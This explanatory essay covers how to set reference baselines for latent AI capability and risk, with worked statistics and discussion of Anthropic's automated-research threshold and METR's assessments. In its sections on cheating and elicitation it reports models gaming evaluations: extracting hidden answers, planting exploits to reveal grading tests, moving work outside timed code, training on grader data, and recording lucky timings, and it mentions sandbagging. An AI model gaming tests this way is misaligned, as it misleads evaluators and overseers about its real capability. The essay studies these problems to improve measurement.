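# Defining reference baselines for AI capability and risk levels that cannot be observed directly

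## What it means to compare a level nobody can observe with a baseline

An AI system's general capability and the risk it poses cannot be observed directly, so researchers estimate them from test scores, the time people need for the same tasks, incident counts and expert judgement. To call such an estimate high, or to claim that it is rising faster than it used to, they need something to compare it with, which is the reference baseline. The comparison matters in practice because AI companies write thresholds into their safety policies, and it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that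 those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that bear on AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

In April 2026, for example, Claude Mythos Preview scored above the straight line that Anthropic's earlier models had followed on the company's capability index. The index gives each model a single number computed from its scores on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). It is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI. The ECI combined nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the result, puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February, at about 153 and Mythos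 Preview, from April, at about 161, with both levels read by eye from Anthropic's chart. At the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year, the index would have risen 2.6 points in those two months, to about 155.6. Mythos Preview was a little over 5 points higher.

Anthropic's fits gave very different estimates of how much progress had sped up, depending on where the faster period began. The pace had risen 1.86 times if that period began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6. The readings by eye are also uncertain, since 8 points amount to about six months of earlier progress and the 4.28 figure implies 8.6. One high point could also reflect a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems), grants that someone who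 looks only at public models can make that case. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR later included, rule it out.

General capability is a *latent level*, a quantity that people cannot measure directly and so infer from other measurements. Benchmark scores are *indicators*, observable things that vary with the latent level, as a count of incidents might vary with risk. A *measurement model* is an equation that gives the indicator as a function of the latent level and error. The line through Anthropic's earlier models, extended to April, served as the *reference baseline*, the level or path against which one compares the current latent level. The *gap* is the estimated current level minus the reference baseline, about 5 points in this case.

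### From test answers to a latent level

Without a measurement model, people can still rank AI models by the share of questions they get right. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, call this scoring and distinguish it from measuring. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is also a score, but people trust it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. If one AI model gets 86 percent on a benchmark and another gets 84, we cannot conclude from these scores alone that the first is more capable. The difference might be noise, or the questions might draw on several abilities that do not rise and fall together.

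For answers that are either right or wrong, the usual measurement model uses the logistic curve. As a test-taker's ability rises relative to the difficulty of a question, the probability of a right answer climbs from near 0 to near 1 along an S-shaped path, slowly at first, fastest in the middle, then slowly again as it nears the top. The formula is

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where e is the constant 2.718... and x, in the simplest version, is ability minus difficulty, both on one scale. When ability equals difficulty, x is 0 and the probability is one half. At x = 1 it is 0.73, at x = 2 it is 0.88, and at x = 3 it is 0.95. The curve is symmetrical, so a test-taker one unit below the difficulty of the question has a probability of 0.27.

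Equal steps in ability therefore produce unequal steps in score. Moving from x = 0 to x = 1 adds 23 percentage points, whereas moving from x = 2 to x = 3 adds only 7. Recovering the ability from a probability p means inverting the curve, with x = ln(p / (1 − p)), and this magnifies errors at the top of the range. An error of 2 percentage points shifts the inferred ability by 0.08 at a score of 50 percent, but by 0.4 or 0.5 at 95 percent, depending on the direction of the error. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory*, a teaching page, similarly explains that a question is most informative about people who have an even chance of answering it correctly. A test has reached *saturation* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them, and it can then add very little to an estimate of the gap between two strong models.

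The measurement model also assumes that general capability exists. Truong and Koyejo take from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom the requirement that a valid test must measure something that exists, and that differences in that thing must cause the differences in results. General capability may not meet this requirement, because the index may only summarise many separate skills that tend to improve together. Truong and Koyejo concede that the data often cannot settle which description is true. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI with IQ, where the spacing of the scale comes from modelling assumptions and a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. This objection seems right, but a gap of 5 points is still evidence that a model does better across the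 benchmarks than the baseline predicts. Treating those 5 points as a fixed amount of capability, or as the same amount that 5 points represented two years earlier, requires a further argument.

Psychology and economics both worked on versions of this problem long before AI researchers did. Psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, infers ability from answers. Its classical theory, which Columbia Public Health traces to Charles Spearman in 1904, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. Later work, including Georg Rasch's in 1960, led to *item response theory* (IRT), a family of models that estimate test-takers' ability and test items' difficulty on one scale. Economics contributed the idea of subtracting an unobservable norm. In 1962 Arthur Okun defined potential output as what the American economy could produce at full employment, which he took to mean 4 percent unemployment,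 and estimated the shortfall in output from how far unemployment exceeded that rate. In an address published in 1968, Milton Friedman named the natural rate of unemployment, the rate to which unemployment tends to return whatever the central bank does, and admitted that economists had no accurate way to estimate it. Economists have often had to make large revisions to their real-time estimates of such norms. They have official statistics for actual output and unemployment, but someone who compares an AI system's capability with a trend has to estimate both the capability and the trend.

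### What to compare the level with

An assessor can compare a system with its own past, with a population of people, or with a world in which the system does not exist. People often use the word "baseline" for all three without distinguishing them, although a system can be far ahead of its own trend and still far behind a human expert.

A comparison with the past uses a trend as its baseline. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks in 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate is a ratio of two rates, whereas a gap is a difference between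 two levels, but the earlier rate is still a baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If the normal pace were 20 percent higher than the one METR used, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6 without any change in what Anthropic's recent models can do.

When the baseline is a human population, the assessor has to choose which people to include. A system may outperform novices and fall short of experts on the same task, so "above human level" means little unless the assessor specifies which humans. METR's time horizon uses skilled workers as the baseline. It is the length of task, measured in skilled humans' working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. That baseline is itself partly estimated. METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that it had measured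 human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others.

A *counterfactual baseline* is the capability or risk that would exist without the AI system under assessment, and *uplift* is the change from that baseline in what people achieve when they have the system. To estimate uplift among software developers, METR ran a study that allowed AI on some tasks and forbade it on others. One developer told METR (2026) about avoiding submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because doing them without AI would be painful. Leaving out such tasks probably made AI look less useful than it was. Researchers cannot check this directly, because the same developer cannot do a task for the first time both with and without AI.

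### The error in the gap

All of these baselines are estimates, so a gap has two sources of error. The *standard error* (SE) of an estimate is the typical distance by which it would vary if researchers could repeat the whole measurement on fresh data. A *95% interval* is a range, roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 such repetitions. For a gap, the standard errors combine as follows:

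SE(gap)² = SE(level)² + SE(baseline)² − 2 cov(level, baseline)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the two estimates tend to err in the same direction, negative when they tend to err in opposite directions, and zero when their errors are unrelated.

In an invented example with numbers close to those of the Mythos case, the new model's estimated level is 160 with a standard error of 3, and the trend predicts 154 with a standard error of 4. The gap is 6. If the two estimates have no covariance, the gap's squared standard error is 9 + 16 = 25, so its standard error is 5 and its 95% interval runs from about −4 to 16. The model may be well above the trend or slightly below it. An analyst who treated the baseline as exact would use only the standard error of 3 and get an interval from 0.1 to 11.9. Because that interval just excludes zero, the model would seem to be above the trend.

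If the covariance is 6, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the squared standard error falls to 25 − 12 = 13 and the standard error to 3.6. The interval narrows to about −1 to 13, which still includes zero. With these numbers, the correlation would have to be above about 0.65 for the interval to exclude zero.

Errors in the level and the baseline should covary positively when the two share a scale, because a mistake in constructing the scale shifts both. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a mathematics index that works this way. Epoch fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Suppose Epoch had overestimated the difference in ability between these two models by 10 percent. A model that should score 160 would come out at 157.3, and a baseline that should be 154 would come out at 151.8. Both numbers would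 be more than 2 points too low, but the gap between them would shrink only from 6 points to about 5.5.

Shared scales do not remove errors that affect only one model, and these errors can be large and lopsided. In its table of record-setting models on the ECI, Epoch AI lists a December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash at 135.16, with an interval extending almost 11 points below that score and less than 2 points above it. A symmetric interval of plus or minus two standard errors describes such a case badly. An analyst can instead resample the data many times, recompute the level and the baseline on each draw, take the difference, and report the middle 95 percent of the results. This also accounts for the covariance between the level and the baseline, since both are computed from the same draw.

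Subtracting the baseline from the level also requires measuring both on the same scale. Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks, so a public ECI trend cannot serve as the baseline for a score on Anthropic's index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could find no clear explanation of why the two indices differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and more agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own.

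Agreement between two indicators is less informative when they share the same errors. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' improvement on the ECI rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, and that METR's time horizons similarly accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* offers another explanation, a measurement artefact common to both. Developers know which kinds of test count, so their models may improve more on those tests than elsewhere. Epoch AI's findings give this some support, because the measures on which it found an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have deliberately trained for improvement. Acceleration on both indicators is therefore good evidence of faster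 progress on that kind of task, but weaker evidence about capability in general.

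## Specifying the baseline and choosing the indicators

An analyst who has already seen the scores can often find one baseline that makes the latest model look exceptional and another that makes it look ordinary. Anthropic's two very different ratios for Mythos Preview, for example, came from the same data. It is therefore safer to write the comparison down before fitting anything. A complete specification answers five questions:

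1. What is the quantity, and in what unit?
2. Whose level is it: one laboratory's, or that of the best public models, and do unreleased models count?
3. What is the reference: a past period, a group of people, or a world without the system?
4. Does the baseline stay fixed, or does it move as new data arrive?
5. How large a gap counts as elevated, and how long must it last?

A time horizon is measured in human working time. This needs spelling out because people misread the unit, for example by taking a two-hour horizon to mean that a system can work alone for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI system that succeeds at a task is typically several times faster than a human. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon applies to that kind of work.

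The choice of which models to measure can also change the answer. METR publishes horizons for public models and warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released when METR's assessment appeared. According to Zvi, including the recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An assessment of what criminals can do with a public model might reasonably exclude unreleased models, but they have to be included to measure how fast a laboratory's own research is going, since its researchers work with them.

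METR took its normal pace of progress from a reference period of March 2024 to October 2025. If that pace were 5 percent lower, the ratio would rise from 1.9 to 2. A modest change in the reference period can therefore change the answer to whether progress has doubled.

A moving baseline is useful for noticing new changes, but it is a poor choice for a safety threshold because a lasting acceleration eventually disappears from the comparison. Suppose a laboratory's models improve by 15 points a year for several years, and by 30 points a year from then on. The ratio of the current pace to a baseline fixed at the earlier pace stays at 2. If an analyst instead compares the current pace with the average of the previous two years, the ratio is 2 in the first year of faster improvement, 1.33 in the second and 1 in the third, although the models are still improving twice as fast as they once did.

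### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and one of its thresholds concerns AI systems that automate research. Anthropic fears a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development, and wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model in July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. On the substitution path, Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research staff at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. On the acceleration path, there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, and automated research is the likely cause.

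Anthropic has changed its wording of the acceleration path. In version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, it separated the ability to automate entry-level research from the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling counts growth in computing power together with better training methods that have the same effect as more computing power. By April 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic referred instead to the pace of AI progress and gave a doubling as an example of dramatic acceleration. Elsewhere in that card, it described the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview against a doubling caused by AI, and by July it had added the condition that the doubling must last. In the Opus 5 card, it said the model had not crossed the threshold because it did not observe "a sustained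 AI-attributable 2× acceleration".

Anthropic does not assume that doubling headcount, or the code each person writes in an hour, doubles progress. Researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale, and faster programming does not give them more chips. Returns to research effort also diminish over time. Technical staff whom Anthropic surveyed about Mythos Preview put their productivity at about 4 times what it would be without AI (a geometric mean, with a wide spread). The company estimated that this raised overall progress by a factor of less than 2, and that reaching 2 would take an uplift roughly ten times as large.

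The simplest formula for this relationship is

pace multiplier = (output multiplier)^ε

where ε, the elasticity, expresses how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. Anthropic gives no value for ε in the card, but its other figures imply one. If an output multiplier of about 40 is needed for a pace multiplier of 2, then ε = ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. Fourfold output would then raise the pace of progress by about 30 percent, and doubled output would raise it by only 14 percent. This is a rough calculation. It assumes that ε is the same for small and large uplifts, which may be wrong if stronger models also help researchers choose better experiments and so waste less computing power. It also starts from what employees believe about their own productivity.

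### What the threshold leaves open

The threshold is clear enough about whose level is meant, since Anthropic assesses the pace of its own progress. The other four items on the list are less settled.

Neither card specifies a unit for the pace of AI progress. Anthropic looks at points on its capability index and at internal measures, which combine productivity estimates with data on how much of its research uses AI. Either could double without the other. It is also unclear whether the threshold concerns what a model could do or what has already happened. As Anthropic concedes, the rise in capability up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own contribution will show up only in its successors. A model could therefore become capable of doubling the pace of progress months before anyone observed a doubling, let alone a sustained one.

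The most important omission in the specification is the reference pace. A doubling could mean twice the earlier pace or twice the pace Anthropic would have today without AI help. Anthropic wants to separate AI's contribution from that of headcount, tools and computing power, which suggests the second meaning. But its capability index only allows a comparison with the past.

Comparing the current pace with the past trend can overstate or understate AI's effect. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20. If extra staff and computing power alone would have raised the pace to 14, AI has multiplied it by only about 1.4, not 2. Now suppose the index still rises by 10 points a year, but would rise by only 5 without AI because good ideas have become much harder to find. AI has then doubled the pace, even though the index rises no faster than before.

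This second case is a problem for Anthropic's argument that overall acceleration works as a rule-out measure. The company writes that if it detects no acceleration in general capabilities, it can be reasonably sure that AI is not causing any. That follows only if the pace without AI would have held steady, but Anthropic itself expects diminishing returns to research effort. Growth in staff and computing power may well have offset the diminishing returns so far, but that would need evidence.

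Anthropic also leaves its baseline open to revision. It has compared recent models with the trend over a fixed period, before Mythos Preview, but it reruns the whole fit each time it updates the data. Anthropic notes that the new values differ from those in earlier reports, though by amounts well within its error bars. An estimate as it stood on a given date is called a *vintage*, and a specification should name the one it uses. The policy has vintages too. Version 3.1 dates from April, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, so a claim that a model is below "the threshold" needs to include the policy's version number.

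Anthropic sets the size of the gap at a factor of 2 but doesn't specify how long it must last to count as "sustained" or how to handle uncertainty in the estimate. METR's 95% interval for the speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could plausibly be above or below 2. If the purpose is to catch a feedback loop early, it would make sense to act once there is a substantial chance that the true figure exceeds 2, rather than wait until the whole interval does.

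The July test also has a stricter condition about causes than the policy wording that Anthropic reports in the same card. The policy requires dramatic acceleration that likely relates to automation, while the July test requires a doubling that AI accounts for. The Indian Express quotes METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration. A 1.9-times acceleration mostly due to AI could satisfy the policy's wording but fail the July test. This may be part of why Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, read the policy as meaning that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

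The substitution path uses a human population as its baseline, but its indicator is difficult to choose. Anthropic's main evidence is the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to employees, watched research being done, and concluded that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing those employees. Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Even if the 18 had been a random sample of staff, one in 18 would be compatible with anywhere from under 1 percent to about 27 percent of all staff holding the first view.

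METR (2026) had objected to a similar survey when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. It also thought Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own evaluations of the model. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic did address acceleration through narrow capabilities and judged it unlikely by default.

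### Saturated tests and faulty items

After settling on the quantity, an analyst has to check whether the indicators still vary with it. A workable order is to examine the spread of scores, then the tasks that strong models fail, then the tasks they pass, and finally to rerun some tests under better conditions. At each stage it matters whether a fault affects the new model and the baseline models equally, because errors that shift both by the same amount cancel out in the gap between them.

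Outsiders often cannot carry out such an audit. Anthropic publishes only part of its internal measures, for competitive reasons. METR saw far more, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR's readers cannot repeat the assessment.

The spread of scores shows when a test is saturated. Anthropic used to rely on a suite of automated research tasks as "rule-out" tests, reasoning that a model that failed them lacked abilities it would need to speed up research. One task was to make a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip, as fast as possible. Anthropic equated a 4-fold speed-up with one hour of human work, a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours, and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up. It passed the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that had one. On the third, which involved writing a compiler,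 it passed 77 percent of the complex tests, short of the 90 percent mark. Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer provided evidence that capabilities were below the threshold.

The kernel task could still separate one model from another, since a speed-up has no fixed maximum and Opus 5 later reached 449 times. But the human scale stopped at 40 hours, far less than the work of an entire research staff. Failing a rule-out test suggests that a model is below the threshold, but a model that passes could be on either side. Anthropic was left with trends in performance, which it calls "highly noisy and backward-looking", and the impressions of its employees.

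Faulty items are easiest to find among the tasks that strong models fail. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems graded by automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

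Faulty tests lower a capable model's score, while memory of the problems raises it. The distortion is worst near the top of the scale, where a large share of the unsolved problems are faulty. A model that gains a few points there may have become better at programming, or it may have learned what the tests require.

Correcting a benchmark also makes it harder to compare levels over time, because older models need to be rescored on the corrected version. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, after addressing errors in 42 percent of all the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from an original 50 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). If the baseline comes from scores on the old set and the new model's level from scores on the corrected one, the gap includes the effect of the corrections. Anthropic similarly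 warns that its newer figures for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, may not match those it reported before, because it found that successful submissions had been marked wrong.

### Cheating and weak elicitation

Looking only at failures would miss the tasks that a model passes by cheating. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it.

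METR then calculated the horizon under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. The interval for the middle row is so wide because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement, and the time-horizon suite is also unreliable above 16 hours.

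The right way to score cheating depends on the quantity being measured. If that quantity is how often the model finishes long tasks in the way its users asked, cheating is a failure. If it is whether the model has the skill, a cheating attempt leaves the answer unknown, because the model might also have been able to finish the task without cheating. Scoring those attempts as failures then probably understates the model's skill, and scoring them as successes probably overstates it.

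METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge whether a model is likely to be dangerous, but an analyst could not then use the judgement as evidence that the model was on trend, because the judgement already relied on that trend.

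Anthropic found the same problem in its research tasks. In one, the goal was to speed up the training of a language model, and Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed portion. In another, Mythos Preview found the data that the grader used for testing and trained its forecasting model on it. Anthropic dropped the trials that failed its checks, and people reviewed all the top-scoring trials.

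A milder version, without any exploit, appeared in ordinary use. After optimising a program, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, many of them on identical code, and recorded a lucky time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best when the typical time was about 7.58. Any indicator that takes the best of many attempts can have this problem, and the remedy is to report the median or fix the number of attempts in advance.

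The last check concerns *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Success on a sound task, without cheating, shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it and may have been given too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions. A score that has passed the earlier checks is therefore best read as a lower bound on capability.

The bound can be far from the true value. On Anthropic's kernel task, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a speed-up of 190 times with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. With an experimental scaffold it reached 427 times. The first result is just below Anthropic's threshold for eight hours of human effort, and the second is well above its threshold for 40 hours. Limits on how much text a model can use also matter. Anthropic had to rerun the evaluations of Opus 4.6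 after discovering a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens (short pieces of words) even when they could handle a million. Outside testers who tried Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tasks reported that its performance was still improving when it reached their token limit.

To reduce the problem, METR first works with each model on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set and checks whether the model had enough tokens. Keeping the two sets apart prevents METR from tuning its setup to the tasks that produce the final estimate. Better elicitation would not help much against *sandbagging*, in which a model underperforms on purpose. Anthropic reports that it found no instances of sandbagging in Opus 5 through its monitoring.

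Even when scores are lower bounds, the gap between them may not be, because the baseline is also a score and may be too low. With the standard scaffold, Mythos Preview's result of 399 times is about double Opus 4.6's 190, which looks like a large jump between two generations. But Opus 4.6 did better with the experimental scaffold than Mythos Preview did with the standard one, so some of the apparent jump may reflect how well the standard scaffold suited each model. If elicitation improves over the years and nobody reruns the older models, the baseline stays too low and the gap comes out too large.

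### Estimating capability from transcripts

When tests saturate, the usual response is to write harder ones, but this is slow and expensive, and models may improve faster than people can write and check new tasks. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), researchers from LASR Labs and several other institutes tried to get more information from the old tests. Two models that answer every question correctly may still reach their answers differently, and the transcripts record how.

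The researchers tested this idea by simulating saturation with past data, because truly saturated benchmarks would have left them nothing to check their estimates against. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group as the reference for the next. A question counted as saturated if the three most capable reference models all answered it correctly. The researchers applied item response theory to the remaining, harder questions to estimate each new model's capability, and treated this estimate as the true value. They withheld the harder questions from the prediction methods, which received only transcripts of correct answers to the saturated questions, along with the reference models' transcripts and known capabilities.

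Pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts and judges which seems to come from the more capable system, worked best. The researchers used the reference models to convert these comparisons into positions on the capability scale. Over 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a method that had only the saturated scores. A typical error therefore fell from about 1.2 units on the capability scale to about 0.5. Scoring each transcript alone gave a mean squared error of 1.01, and simple features such as length gave 0.86. Pairwise judging did best in coding, with a mean squared error of 0.14 against 2.14. In science and mathematics, its advantage was not statistically significant.

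These results are encouraging, but the comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Saturated scores cannot separate the new models, so the score-only method assigned each of them the average capability of the previous half-year's models, which in effect assumes no progress. Extending the trend would have been a stronger baseline.

The larger problem is that the method depends on reference models. When the researchers repeated the exercise for early 2025, the references were models that answered directly, while five of the eight new models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics, the judges' error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models and 6.20 for the reasoning models, whose capability they underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts cut the error only to 3.37, so the extra text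 accounted for only part of it. The references predated a change in the relation between how a model writes and how capable it is.

Greater capability alone did not cause the same trouble, since errors from pairwise judging did not grow as new models moved further beyond the strongest reference. The method also beat the score-only estimate for all six closed models tested in coding, including GPT-5.6 Sol, even though companies usually withhold the reasoning of such models. In mathematics and science, however, it failed to beat the score-only estimate in four of the ten half-year tests, and three of those four fell outside early 2025. Pairwise judging therefore seems a reasonable way to keep an old coding or cybersecurity benchmark useful while models improve along familiar lines. It is much less reliable for warning of a new kind of model, because it badly underestimated the first reasoning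 models, just when capabilities jumped.

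## Estimating a capability level from benchmark scores

After checking the benchmarks, an analyst still has to combine their scores into one capability level for each AI model. Averaging the scores doesn't work, because different AI models have been tested on different benchmarks. A new model that averages 60 percent on hard benchmarks may be far more capable than an old one that averages 80 percent on easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a measurement model for this problem, and the ECI applies the same approach to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. The paper covers 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, but it has scores for only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairs, or about a fifth.

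### Linking benchmarks through the models that took them

The measurement model predicts the score of AI model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic curve, C_m is the AI model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. A predicted score of 50 percent still means the two are equal. The slope, α_b, determines how fast scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues interpret it as a sign of how much the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep. A rise from 27 to 73 percent takes two-thirds of a unit of capability with a slope of 3, and two units with a slope of 1.

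The equation has the same form as a common version of item response theory, but it applies to a benchmark's average score instead of the answers to individual questions. The researchers used average scores so they could include a wide range of benchmarks, many of which have no question-level results available.

AI models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and scored 50 percent, while a new model was tested only on a hard one and scored 73 percent. A third model was tested on both and scored 88 percent on the easy benchmark and 27 percent on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's capability is 2 units above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 1 unit below that of the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 3 units more difficult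 than the easy one. The old model's capability equals the difficulty of the easy benchmark, and the new model's is 1 unit above that of the hard one. The new model is therefore 4 units more capable than the old one.

An error in the third model's scores would also distort the comparison between the other two. If its developer had trained it specially for the easy benchmark, so that it scored 95 percent there, the hard benchmark would seem almost 4 units harder than the easy one. The new model's lead over the old one would grow to almost 5 units, though neither model had changed. Using many linking models reduces this risk, and a slope cannot be estimated from only one model. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped every AI model with three or fewer benchmark scores. When they required less overlap, the estimates stayed similar, but more models received implausibly high or low capability estimates.

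To fit the equation, the researchers start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. An algorithm then adjusts them together to minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed scores. The researchers add a penalty to this sum, known as *regularisation*, that grows with the squares of the parameters and so limits extreme estimates. Without it, a model that scored 100 percent on every test would get an infinite capability estimate, because the logistic curve approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. The fit has 253 free parameters, about one for every five scores, and usually takes a few seconds at most.

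The scores vary in quality. Epoch AI ran a few of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but most results came from outside testers, who often used different scaffolds for different models. When a model had several scores from different evaluation settings, Ho and colleagues took the highest. This partly corrects for weak elicitation, but it also favours lucky runs and models tested more often.

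### A scale with no natural zero or unit

The predictions depend only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. They therefore stay the same if we add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if we multiply them all by 10 and divide every slope by 10. This is an *identifiability* problem, meaning that several sets of parameters fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind could not determine which is right. The regularisation penalty favours some sets over others, but only because their numbers are smaller.

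The capability scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older benchmark of commonsense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting has 2.65. These values correspond directly to expected WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 percent, but they don't convert as simply to scores on other tests. The researchers also tried other benchmarks as the anchor, which usually changed the estimates very little.

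The ratio of two capability scores depends on where the scale's zero is set, so it doesn't show how many times as capable one model is as another. GPT-5's score of 2.65 is about 1.7 times GPT-4's 1.60, but if the zero were 100 units lower, the scores would be 102.65 and 101.60, and the ratio would be about 1.01. Ratios of differences are the same for any choice of zero and unit, and so are ratios of rates of progress on one scale. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, on its high setting, scored 2.16, which is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

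The public ECI instead has its two fixed points of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 version) and 150 for GPT-5. GPT-5 has several reasoning settings, and Epoch AI specified the medium one in a reply to comments on its launch post. The conversion from any other version of the scale is

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

One unit on the paper's scale equals about 23 ECI points, judging from models that appear in both sets of results. Frontier models in the paper improved by 0.55 units a year, which would be about 13 ECI points.

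The choice of setting hardly matters for the anchor, since Epoch AI put GPT-5 at 150.00 on medium and 149.63 on high, a difference too small to be meaningful. Medium came out ahead even though high did better on both of the benchmarks listed for the two settings in the same table, with 91 percent against 87 on a mock mathematics competition and 27 percent against 25 on FrontierMath. Other tests, which the two settings may not have shared, presumably lowered the index for high.

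### Losing precision at both ends of a test

With a slope and a difficulty included, the inverted logistic curve turns a score p into an estimate of capability:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

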